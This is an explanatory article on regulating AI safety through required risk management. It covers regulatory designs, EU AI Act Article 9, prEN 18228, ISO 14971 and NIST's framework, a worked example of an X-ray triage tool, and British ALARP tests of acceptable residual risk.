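# Regulating the safety, security and robustness of AI applications through risk management

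## What does it mean to regulate AI through risk management?

Regulation through risk management legally requires a company to look for harms its product could cause, reduce them, and keep watching for new ones once the product is on sale. A public authority checks how well the company does this, but the company largely decides how to design the product. Legal scholars call this management-based regulation, and governments used it for food plants, chemical works and polluting factories before applying it to artificial intelligence (AI).

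People who argue about AI regulation often use the same term for different things, so it helps to define the terms first. "Performance-based" regulation can mean requiring a braking test or requiring a written safety plan, and "risk-based" has at least three meanings.

### Four designs for a safety rule

The most useful scheme comes from *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 US National Academies study of dangerous industries. It sorts rules into four designs, by whether they require an action or a result and whether they target one contributor to the harm or the harm as a whole. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies the scheme to AI and argues that required management should be the main design.

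| Design | National Academies' term | What the law fixes | Applied to braking for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed means (a prescriptive rule) | Micro-means | An action or a feature | The car must sound a warning of a set pitch |
| Prescribed results (a performance standard) | Micro-ends | A measurable result | The car must stop short of a test mannequin |
| Required management (management-based regulation) | Macro-means | A process for finding and reducing risks | The maker must work out when the brakes could miss a pedestrian, and act on the answer |
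| General duty or liability | Macro-ends | The harm to avoid | The maker pays if its car runs someone over |

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes without waiting for the driver. The American rule for it, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, combines two of the designs. It prescribes the means of warning the driver. The sound must have a fundamental frequency of at least 800 hertz and pulse six to twelve times a second, and a steady red symbol must light up near the driver's line of sight. An inspector can check all of this with simple instruments. But a manufacturer that finds drivers react faster to a vibrating seat must still fit the sound and the red symbol.

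The standard prescribes the result of the braking, which is that the car must not hit the mannequin. In one test, an adult mannequin crosses the road at 5 km/h while the car approaches at any speed between 10 and 60 km/h, by day and in near-darkness, with dipped and with full headlamps. The maker can choose whether the car detects the mannequin with cameras, radar or something else.

The drawback of that freedom is that the no-contact requirement applies only in the tests. The child mannequin appears in only one scenario, a daylight test in which it steps out from behind two stationary cars. Every test takes place on a dry surface, with no rain or fog.

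A performance standard also needs a regulator who can predict what manufacturers will be able to achieve. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, issued the automatic emergency braking standard in 2024 with a deadline of September 2029 for most manufacturers. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports NHTSA's estimate that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and describes the car industry's lawsuit against it. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed extending the deadline to September 2031. Its administrator explained in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

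Those tests don't make a company consider rain, but a requirement to manage risk would. The company would have to list the conditions in which its system might miss a pedestrian, decide what to do about each, carry out those decisions, check whether they worked, and repeat the process when the cars or the roads change. Managers call this loop "plan-do-check-act". The company would write the plan down, and a regulator or an outside auditor could read it and object.

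Coglianese and Crum consider how required risk management might have affected a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing the street at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. The human on board, who was supposed to take over, was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that if the law had required an outside review of the company's safety plan, the reviewer might have called for more testing at night. This is a guess, which they acknowledge with "perhaps". A fixed test set by the regulator might have exposed the same weakness, since any regulator can anticipate the danger of darkness. Requiring companies to manage risks themselves is more useful for dangers that the regulator has not thought of but the company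 could.

The shortest kind of rule is a general duty. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act, for instance, obliges employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure employees. Liability works similarly, by making a company pay after harm occurs. Either can change behaviour in advance. Cleaners, for example, put out wet-floor signs because somebody might slip and sue. The National Academies doubt that this is enough by itself. A company may believe that the accident will never happen, or know that bankruptcy and insurance limit what it would pay, and no payment makes up for a catastrophe.

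The common labels fit these designs badly. Many people use "prescriptive" only for rules about equipment, but rules that require management are also prescriptive in the ordinary sense, since they order companies to manage themselves in a particular way and accept no substitute. "Performance-based" is even more confusing. Some professionals use it for tests such as the one with the mannequin and others use it for management plans, although a company with an excellent plan can still make a car that fails the test.

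In practice, laws rarely use only one regulatory design. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, a later chapter of the same study, draws on the regulation of pipelines and offshore oil and gas in the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway. Regulators in all four countries used a mix of designs. The National Academies add that rules requiring a management system usually accompany narrower rules about particular sources of danger.

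The European Union's AI Act also mixes approaches. It bans some practices, sets standards for the statistical properties of training data, and requires high-risk systems to have risk management that is a "continuous iterative process". Coglianese and Crum favour required management but also accept fixed rules where a danger is well understood. For example, they suggest the law could require developers to make a chatbot give crisis line details when a user asks how to self-harm.

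### Three meanings of "risk-based"

Politicians and companies call many AI laws "risk-based". The phrase can refer to any of three practices, and a law can adopt one without the others.

- **Sorting systems into tiers.** The legislator decides which uses of AI are dangerous and attaches heavier duties to them. The EU's version, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) lays it out, runs from prohibited practices through high-risk systems and systems with transparency risks down to a remainder that the Act leaves unregulated.
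- **Obliging companies to manage risk.** This is management-based regulation.
- **Aiming inspections.** The regulator has more companies than inspectors, so it visits the ones where it expects the most harm.

For a program that reads chest X-rays, the risk tiers determine whether the strict part of the law applies. The duty to manage risk determines what the program's maker has to do day to day, and the inspection policy determines whether the regulator ever comes to check.

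A ban on a type of AI is risk-based in the sense that it sorts AI into tiers by risk, but it doesn't require companies to manage risks. A law can also require every employer in a country to manage risks without first sorting them into tiers. Regulators can target their inspections under any of the four designs, because they do so to cope with a shortage of staff. Britain's Chief Inspector of Factories said in 1970 that permanently stationing an inspector at every factory was as unthinkable as making every fifth car on the road a police car.

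These approaches also fail in different ways. Risk tiers fail when legislators put a dangerous use in a low tier, and a company's risk management fails when the company overlooks or downplays a danger. Targeted inspections depend on good information about where the danger is, much of which comes from the companies themselves.

### Hazard, risk and residual risk

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a moving car whose software fails to recognise a person in the road. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a braking system misses 10 of every million pedestrians it meets, and that one miss in five ends in a death. The risk is then two deaths per million encounters. If better night cameras cut the misses to 4, the risk falls to 0.8. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after protective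 measures. Slower driving in towns would instead reduce the severity, because fewer misses would end in a death.

Multiplying probability by severity can give different risks the same product. This is true of a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths, but few people would treat them alike. A risk assessment should therefore show probability and severity separately as well as their product.

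A protective measure can create new hazards, which form part of the residual risk. With automatic braking, a car may brake hard for no reason and cause the driver behind to crash into it. The American standard therefore includes tests for false alarms. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and between two stationary cars, and must not brake sharply on its own.

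### Safety, security and robustness

Safety, security and robustness are different properties, but they are often grouped together. They form the first of five principles for AI in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023).

A system is safe when the risk of harm from its use is acceptably low. It is secure when people who deliberately try to steal from it, alter it or disable it fail to do so. Robustness is its ability to keep performing acceptably when inputs or conditions change, by accident or by attack. The last two overlap where an attacker tampers with what the system sees or reads, but a system can have any one of the three and lack the others:

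- **Safe, but neither secure nor robust.** For a program that recommends films, the worst outcome Coglianese and Crum can think of is that customers cancel their subscriptions. It stays harmless even if a rival can copy its code and its suggestions turn to nonsense every Christmas, when whole families share one account.
- **Secure, but neither safe nor robust.** Imagine braking software that no outsider can alter, and that sees pedestrians by day and misses them at night. The second half of that is close to life. In preliminary tests of cars from the 2025 model year, NHTSA found that current systems had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light.
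- **Robust, but neither safe nor secure.** Imagine a social media feed whose makers built it to maximise viewing time, and which does so on every phone and for every kind of user, while its user records lie on an unprotected server. It can dependably show a distressed teenager more of what distresses her. Coglianese and Crum recount the case of a 14-year-old girl in London who had viewed recommended posts about suicide and self-harm before she took her own life; a coroner named social media as a contributing factor.

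Robustness is the least familiar of the three outside engineering, but it matters a great deal for AI because models learn from examples. Coglianese and Crum describe how a model for chest X-rays might learn to sort the images by the timestamp in the corner rather than by anything in the patient's chest. Such a model could score well at the hospital that supplied its training images but fail at one that prints timestamps differently. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for this kind of difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use.

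### From factory law to AI

Britain came to require risk management after more than a century of writing detailed rules. By 1970, its workplace safety law consisted of nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations under them. Parliament had added most of them one at a time, often after a disaster. About 1,000 people a year still died at work. The government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board. Its 1972 report, the Robens Report, became the founding document of the modern British system.

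The committee complained partly that regulations took too long to make. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) recounts that a new regulation took five years on average from first draft to law, and one took fifteen. The committee also complained about what the rules covered. They dealt with guards on machines, ventilation and lighting, and largely passed over training, supervision and the way managers organised the work. Only one in six of the accidents that employers reported under the Factories Act involved a breach of a specific regulation. That figure could also mean that the rules had prevented most of the accidents they covered and that Parliament needed more of them, but the committee concluded that "We need a more effectively self-regulating system" (the report is attached to Payne (2018), *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*). It held that primary responsibility lay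 with "those who create the risks and those who work with them".

Self-regulation in this sense was still backed by law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended protection to virtually all workers, including some 8 million who had had none. It set broad goals and left employers to work out how to meet them, a duty that now includes written risk assessments. Inspectors still advise employers, and the state can prosecute those who fail to comply. The committee wanted criminal proceedings only for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences, but it also thought the fines of its day were too small to trouble large firms.

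The Robens Report had critics from the start. It named apathy as the most important reason for accidents, which many readers took as blaming the injured, although the committee held managers at least as responsible. Sirrs (2015) collects the objections in *Accidents and Apathy*. Patrick Kinnersly, a critic at the time, called the idea that employers and workers share an interest in safety "a dangerous myth". Later scholars argued that the system depends on every partner doing its part, so cutting the inspectors' budget weakens all of it. Ashton cites Sirrs's finding that the committee quickly dismissed the trade unions' request for more inspectors and higher fines. The same concern applies to any management-based regulation, because someone competent has to review the plans that companies write for themselves.

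Food safety regulation developed in a similar way. Food factories' products and processes vary so much that one set of instructions could not cover them all. Regulators instead required many factories to plan their own controls using a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). The producer examines each step of its process to find where contamination could enter. It then identifies the steps that can stop contamination, such as heating, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum temperature. It monitors those limits, corrects any failures and keeps records for inspectors, so the regulator does not need to know every recipe.

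Coglianese and Crum see the same approach in newer documents on AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology built its voluntary framework for AI risks on the plan-do-check-act loop. A company following the framework would write down what its system is for, how the system could fail and whom a failure could hurt, and revisit those answers after release. The EU's AI Act requires a comparable process for high-risk systems.

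Risk management suits AI because AI has such varied uses. The same model may draft letters for a bank and summarise patient notes for a clinic, and no single set of instructions or tests fits both. AI also changes quickly. In the five years it once took to write a British factory regulation, a developer may replace its models several times.

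## What must a company do to manage the risks of an AI system?

To manage the risks of an AI system, a company works out what the system is for and what could go wrong. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the result with limits it has set. It reduces the risks that are too high, tests whether the reductions work, and evaluates the risk that remains. After release it keeps collecting evidence, and it returns to the earlier steps when the evidence or the system changes. It keeps records of these steps in a risk management file.

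The following example and its figures are invented. A company sells hospitals a tool that flags urgent chest X-rays, such as those that show a collapsed lung. One hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 100 are urgent. Its doctors read flagged scans within an hour and the rest in order of arrival, which can take two days.

### Four versions of one process

In the European Union, Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow the risk management process. Suppose the X-ray tool is one of these systems. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Its ten short paragraphs name the steps but leave most of the method unspecified.

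A European standard is meant to supply the method. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), usually known by its number, prEN 18228, is a draft from the two bodies that write most European technical standards. Its cover warns that the text may change without notice. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a sales page for the draft, lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. (What legal weight the finished standard would carry is a separate matter.)

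The draft takes much of its structure from ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, whose current edition dates from 2019. The two have nearly the same sequence of clauses, and the draft's definition of a risk management file comes directly from ISO 14971. The draft adds a clause on testing and an annex on fundamental rights. It lacks ISO 14971's separate clauses on weighing a device's medical benefits against a risk that the maker cannot reduce further, and on new risks that a protective measure creates.

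The voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is looser. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers responsibilities and policies, "map" covers the system's purpose and possible effects, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers the response to risks. A company can use only some parts of the framework, in almost any order. NIST is revising this version. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That would affect the framework's category on workforce diversity, for example, but should leave the steps below largely unchanged.

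| Step | AI Act, Article 9 | Draft prEN 18228 | ISO 14971 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the intended use and foreseeable misuse | 9(2)(a)–(b) | 6.2.1–6.2.2 | 5.2 | Map 1.1 |
| Identify hazards | 9(2)(a) | 6.2.3–6.2.4 | 5.3–5.4 | Map 1.1, 4.1 |
| Estimate probability and severity | 9(2)(b) | 6.3 | 5.5 | Map 5.1 |
| Judge the risk against criteria | 9(2)(b), 9(5) | 4.4, 7 | 6 | Map 1.5 |
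| Add controls | 9(2)(d), 9(5)(a)–(c) | 9.1 | 7.1 | Manage |
| Test | 9(6)–(8) | 8, 9.2 | 7.2 | Measure 2.3 |
| Judge what remains | 9(5) | 9.3, 10 | 7.3, 8 | Measure 2.6 |
| Monitor and repeat | 9(2)(c) | 12 | 10 | Measure 2.4 |

A company that already manages risk under other EU product laws does not need a second system, because Article 9 lets it combine the AI requirements with its existing process. A medical device maker still has to look for more kinds of harm, because ISO 14971 covers injury to people and damage to property or the environment, while Article 9 also covers harm to fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination.

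### Intended use, misuse and hazards

The company starts by writing down the system's intended purpose, including the setting and conditions of use. For the X-ray tool, this might be "to sort adult chest X-rays by urgency for a radiologist, using images from these four scanner models". The legal definition of intended purpose also covers promotional material, so if the company promises in a sales brochure that the tool spots healthy patients, it must assess that use too.

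The company must then consider misuse that it could reasonably foresee. This includes accidents as well as deliberate abuse and, under the draft standard, possible interactions with other AI systems. For example, a busy doctor might assume that a scan is healthy because the system didn't flag it. A hospital might buy a fifth model of scanner, or staff might use a tool built for adults on a child's scan. Article 9 specifically requires providers to consider people under 18.

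Article 9 requires the provider to estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but its call for measures refers only to risks identified under the intended use. Because a later paragraph on controls refers to all the risks evaluated, the article is most sensibly read as covering misuse throughout the process. The draft standard includes misuse in risk identification from the start.

Once the company has written down the tool's uses, it can look for hazards. The draft separates the hazard from the hazardous situation and the harm, which helps a team see where it could intervene. Here the hazard is that the tool misses a collapsed lung. The hazardous situation is that the scan waits in the ordinary queue, and the harm is that the patient gets worse during the wait. The file would also record that the software might crash and leave the queue unsorted, that false alarms might delay real emergencies,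 and that the tool might work less well for women than for men.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information, so the company need not list everything that can go wrong in a hospital. For example, Article 9 covers the risk that a tool makes a shortage of radiologists more dangerous, but not the shortage itself.

The AI Act gives companies little help in finding hazards. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into 87 duties, which four people with AI backgrounds sorted. Only a minority of the duties directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. Most required a process or a document. A good process may uncover a danger that no legislator listed, but a team that knows little about how AI fails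 could comply with many of these duties and still miss the important hazard. The draft standard has an annex of example hazards, and Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a separate checklist for managing AI risks among the documents under development.

### Estimating the risk and judging it

The company estimates a probability and a severity for each hazard. Medical device engineers often split the probability into the chance that the hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then causes harm. Suppose the first version of the X-ray tool has a sensitivity of 88%, meaning that it flags 88 of every 100 urgent scans. It misses 12 a year at this hospital. If the delay seriously harms one in ten of these patients, the expected number harmed is 1.2 a year.

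The "one in ten" is the less reliable of these two numbers, because the company can measure missed scans in a test but has to infer how delay affects patients. NIST suggests drawing on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the development team. It also asks companies to document any risk that they cannot or will not measure, which is useful because readers may otherwise assume that a risk with no estimate is no risk at all.

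The company then compares the estimate with a limit. The draft standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the level, so the company has to choose one and defend it. It should write the limit into its plan before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to set the limit to match them. Suppose it allows at most 3 missed urgent scans a year at a hospital of this size, which corresponds to 0.3 seriously harmed patients. The first version of the tool misses an estimated 12, which is over the limit.

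Many companies make this judgement with a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each square is green, amber or red. Risk matrices are popular because a team can fill one in without exact figures, but neither Article 9 nor ISO 14971 requires one.

Risk matrices can rank risks wrongly, as the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). This happens partly because a matrix treats all values within a band as equal. Suppose a matrix classes an event as "rare" if it happens less than once a year and "severe" if it causes patients to spend more than 100 extra days in hospital. Rare severe events are amber, and more frequent severe events are red. An outage that happens 0.9 times a year and causes 900 extra days each time is amber, with an expected total of 810 days a year. A fault that happens twice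 a year and causes 110 extra days each time is red, with an expected total of 220. A company that deals with red risks first would start with the smaller one.

The problem is worse when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is common in safety work. For example, a simple grid might have four squares, with probability and severity both running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. A hazard rates "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is above. If the two values add up to 0.75 for every hazard, one with a severity of 0.4 and a probability of 0.35 rates low, and its risk (probability times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a probability of 0.65 rates medium, but its risk is only 0.065. Every hazard that this grid rates low is a larger risk than every hazard it rates medium, so picking hazards at random would work better. Cox called grids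 "worse than useless" in such cases, and calculated that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

Cox assumes that risk is probability times severity. A company that gives extra weight to catastrophes could defend some rankings that Cox would count as errors, but it would need to explain the weighting, because a coloured square on a grid doesn't show it. Where figures exist, the file should contain them. Grids are easier to defend for harms that are hard to measure, such as an intrusion on privacy, but even then the team should record why it chose the square.

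### Controls, in order

Article 9 also fixes the order in which a provider looks for ways to reduce a risk. ISO 14971 has the same order:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through the design of the system, as far as is technically feasible.
2. Add protective measures, where appropriate, against risks that the design cannot eliminate.
3. Give the people who use the system information and, where appropriate, training.

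The same order makes sense for a machine with a blade. The maker first asks whether the blade needs to be exposed, then fits a guard, and only then adds a warning label. A design change works no matter who is on duty, while a guard works only until somebody removes it. A warning works only if somebody reads it, remembers it and has time to act on it, which a doctor may not have at three in the morning.

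An AI developer can sometimes remove a hazard. If the X-ray tool never displays the word "normal", no doctor can mistake that label for a diagnosis. Missed urgent scans are harder to eliminate, because only a tool that flags every scan would never miss one. The company can catch more urgent scans by lowering the score at which the tool flags them, but this also creates more false alarms, which move to the front of the queue. If the tool wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 non-urgent scans each year, there are 495 false alarms. At 20% there would be 1,980, and the real emergencies would have to wait behind them.

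So the company improves the model instead. It finds that many of the missed scans come from portable machines. Such scans were scarce in its training data, so it retrains the model with more of them. Sensitivity rises to 92% and the misses fall from 12 to 8, which is still above the limit of 3, so the company adds a protective measure. The software now puts every unflagged scan from the emergency department on a second list, which a doctor checks within two hours. This second reading catches 6 of the 8 missed urgent scans, which leaves 2.

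The rule counts as a protective measure because the software creates the list itself. If the manual only advised hospitals to check emergency scans early, that would be information, the weakest kind of control. The company must still inform hospitals about the remaining risks by telling them which scanners it tested, how often the tool misses an urgent scan, and that an unflagged scan may still be urgent.

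The second-reading rule alone would have cut the misses from 12 to 3, which is exactly the company's limit. Meeting that limit would not by itself have excused the company from retraining the model, because Article 9 requires providers to reduce risk through design as far as technically feasible. That requirement does not mention cost, although the article as a whole covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce. A company that relied on the cheaper second-reading rule alone would need to record why a better model was not feasible. NIST's framework is more permissive, since it lists recalibration, reducing the impact and removing the system among the possible responses without ranking them.

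### Testing, and the risk that remains

Article 9 first requires the provider to test the system to find the right controls, which is how the company learned about the portable machines. The provider must test again, before release at the latest, to check that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements. It must set the metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" beforehand. The draft standard also expects a written test plan, which goes into the file.

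The word "probabilistic" matters because a test on a sample gives a range rather than an exact figure. Suppose the company collects 500 urgent scans. The tool flags 460 of them, and doctors following the second-reading rule catch 30 of the remaining 40. Both miss the other 10, or 2%, which matches the estimate of 2 a year. But with a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%, so the true figure for the hospital could be above the limit of 3.

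Whether the tool passes therefore depends on the rule the company set in advance. If the threshold applies to the best estimate, the tool passes. If the upper end of the interval must be below 3%, the tool fails, and the company would need about 1,150 urgent scans with the same success rate to pass. Article 9 allows either rule, because it requires only that the thresholds suit the intended purpose. The stricter rule gives patients more protection against a sample that happens to make the tool look better than it is, but it costs the company much more.

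An average can also hide the fact that the tool works badly for one group. Suppose that 300 of the 500 test scans are of men and 200 are of women, and that the tool misses 15 of the men's (5%) and 25 of the women's (12.5%). The total is still 40, so a file that gave only the total would not reveal the possible discrimination. NIST asks for a separate evaluation of fairness, and wants experts who did not build the system, or independent assessors, to take part in regular assessments. Article 9 itself does not require a tester from outside the development team.

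After the tests, the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If two scans a year go unnoticed and one such case in ten leads to serious harm, an average of 0.2 patients a year are seriously harmed, or one every five years. This is within the limit for that hazard. Article 9 also requires the overall residual risk to be acceptable, since many small risks can add up to a large one. If software crashes and false alarms each add 0.1, the total is 0.4. The company needs a second criterion for this total, and the draft standard has a separate procedure for setting one. A senior manager can then approve the release, and the company records both figures and its reasons for accepting them in the file.

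### After release

Article 9 requires the provider to use what it learns from monitoring when it evaluates the risks. The draft standard divides this into collecting information, reviewing it and deciding what to do. A provider that collects complaints in a support inbox but doesn't read them would satisfy only the first part.

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ slightly from those the model was trained on, and sensitivity drops to 85%. The company must first notice the drop, which is difficult with only 100 urgent scans a year, and then redo its estimate. The tool now misses 15 urgent scans a year. If the second-reading rule still catches three quarters of them, an average of 3.75 a year are still missed, and the risk is above the limit again.

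That assumption also needs checking. The company measured the three-quarters figure on images from the old scanners, and whatever confuses the software on the new ones may confuse doctors too. If they catch only half of the missed scans, 7 or 8 remain. The file should therefore record each number with the conditions it depends on, so that when the equipment changes, the team knows which estimates it can no longer rely on.

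The company works through the controls again in the same order. Retraining the model on images from the new scanner is the best remedy, and a sensitivity of 88% would be enough to bring the unnoticed scans back down to 3. Because retraining may take months, the company could meanwhile put every unflagged scan from the new machine on the second list. For this to be enough, doctors would have to catch at least four fifths of the misses, up from three quarters. The company should also tell its other customers, because some may have bought the same scanner.

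The company could instead tell the hospital to switch the tool off, but then all 100 urgent scans would join the ordinary queue. Even if doctors still checked the emergency scans early and caught three quarters of the urgent ones, 25 a year would wait, compared with about 4 when the tool is on. ISO 14971 allows a company to weigh benefits against risks in this way, but only when further risk reduction is not practicable, so the comparison would not excuse the company from retraining the tool. Article 9 does not mention benefits. It does not stop a company from considering them when it sets its criteria, but the company would have to have done so before the new scanner arrived.

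## How much remaining risk is acceptable?

Laws and regulators use different tests to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. British employers must reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, and then to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A third test compares an AI system with a person doing the same task. The X-ray company in the example above chose a limit of 3 missed urgent scans a year, and would have to defend that number differently under each test.

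### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

The British test comes from a case in which a section of underground roadway in a coal mine collapsed and killed a Mr Edwards. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which replied that shoring up the road would have been prohibitively expensive, as the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable* recounts. The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to secure the roof and sides of such roads. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary, an owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach.

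The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in 1949. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk had to be weighed against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner had a defence only if the risk was insignificant compared with that sacrifice, so that there was a "gross disproportion" between them. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 uses the same idea in its general duties, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, still relies on the Edwards test. Engineers usually say "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which HSE treats as equivalent. The test's legal basis is weaker than HSE's reliance on it suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the British safety press, points out that Edwards was a civil injury claim and predates the 1974 Act. It also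 reports that Lord Mance criticised the gross disproportion test in a later appeal, Baker.

HSE combines this test with limits on the yearly risk of death. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the regulator's 2001 account of how it makes decisions, treats a risk above 1 in 1,000 for a worker as unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", and HSE does not usually ask for further reductions unless a reasonably practicable measure is available. People may tolerate a risk between these limits for its benefits, but the company must keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically.

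The limit for workers is high. Someone who faced a 1-in-1,000 risk of death every year for 40 years would have about a 1-in-25 chance of dying from it. HSE wrote that the limits "rarely bite", because risks in most industries are much lower. Construction workers, for example, had a yearly risk of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000. HSE also described the figures as guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks.

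The limits came from a recommendation in Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He recommended that HSE publish tolerable levels of risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them. He thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk.

### Calculating gross disproportion

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company runs driverless forklift trucks in its warehouses. Its engineers estimate that the trucks will kill 0.05 workers a year, or one every 20 years. Remote supervisors who can stop a truck would remove this risk and would cost £200,000 a year. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is 0.05 × £2 million, or £100,000 a year, which is half the cost of the supervisors.

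An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the supervisors. But British law presumes that the company will adopt the measure, so, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, a measure can cost more than its benefits and still be reasonably practicable. No fixed formula sets how much more, but nuclear inspectors at HSE start from a rule of thumb that allows costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the factor is two for low risks and ten for high ones. By this rule, the warehouse company should probably hire the supervisors, since they would cost only twice the benefits. If the trucks instead posed a low risk to passers-by, the case would be borderline.

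The company may also have left out some benefits and savings. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* requires it to count the injuries and ill health that a measure prevents, and to deduct any savings from the cost. If the supervisors also prevented injuries valued at £50,000 a year and saved £20,000 in damaged stock, the net cost would be £180,000 and the benefit £150,000, so the ratio of cost to benefit would fall to 1.2.

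The value placed on a death matters too. *£2m fatal accident value is not the cost to society* (Francis, 2018), a letter to a transport journal, discusses the £2 million that Britain's Department for Transport used as the value of preventing a fatal accident. The department cautioned that such values are not the actual costs of accidents. HSE's checklist gives £1,336,800 per death at 2003 prices. With that figure and no other benefits counted, the ratio for the supervisors would be almost exactly 3, the top of the inspectors' range for workers. HSE notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. A company that wants to refuse a measure should therefore show how its answer changes when the assumptions change.

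The company also can't argue that it can't afford a precaution, because HSE ignores a company's size and finances. It can use a cost-benefit analysis to refuse a precaution that HSE recognises as good practice only if its alternative is at least as effective. If several measures pass the test, it must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even when another is much cheaper.

The ratio doesn't account for how the risk is spread. If 500 workers share the risk from the trucks equally, each has a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which is in the tolerable range. If only 40 people work near the trucks, each has a yearly risk of 1 in 800. The expected number of deaths and the ratio of 2 are the same in both cases, but the risk to each of the 40 is above HSE's limit. The company would then have to reduce it even if the supervisors cost £2 million.

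Rare disasters show how much the method depends on the estimated probability. HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years, where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The estimated chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year. Multiplying the harm by the chance over the plant's life gives a benefit of £9,283 for eliminating the risk, so even with a factor of ten the company might have to spend only about £93,000. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000 a year, the figure would be about £930,000. HSE's separate criterion for major industrial sites treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. But applying that criterion also requires a good estimate, which the developer of a new AI system with no accident record may not have.

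In practice, HSE decides most cases by comparing a company's precautions with recognised good practice, without doing these calculations. A new technology may have no established good practice of its own. The company then has to follow whatever existing practice applies and compare the remaining risk with the cost of further measures.

### "As far as possible" and "as far as technically feasible"

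A stricter approach requires companies to reduce risk as far as they can, regardless of cost. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable. A provider can always run one more test or add one more safeguard, so the requirement sets no stopping point.

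Fraser and Bello y Villarino support this with the history of medical device regulation. In 2010, the Commission objected to an international standard that let device makers consider cost when reducing risks. The standard's publishers then clarified that manufacturers could not consider cost in Europe. The organisations that certify devices reported that they no longer knew "where to stop reducing risk". Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that such a rule makes companies less trustworthy, because they still weigh costs but hide how they do it.

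European device law allows makers to stop reducing risk where further reduction would worsen the balance of benefits and risks. For example, reducing the power of an electrosurgical tool below its effective level would make it safer but useless. The 2021 draft of the AI Act omitted this qualification.

The European Parliament proposed changes in 2023, some of which reached the final Article 9(5), as the European Commission publishes it:

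| | Commission draft, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce risks through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Remaining risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Outside experts and stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved when relevant | Not mentioned |
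| Measures weighed against benefits | No | Yes | No |

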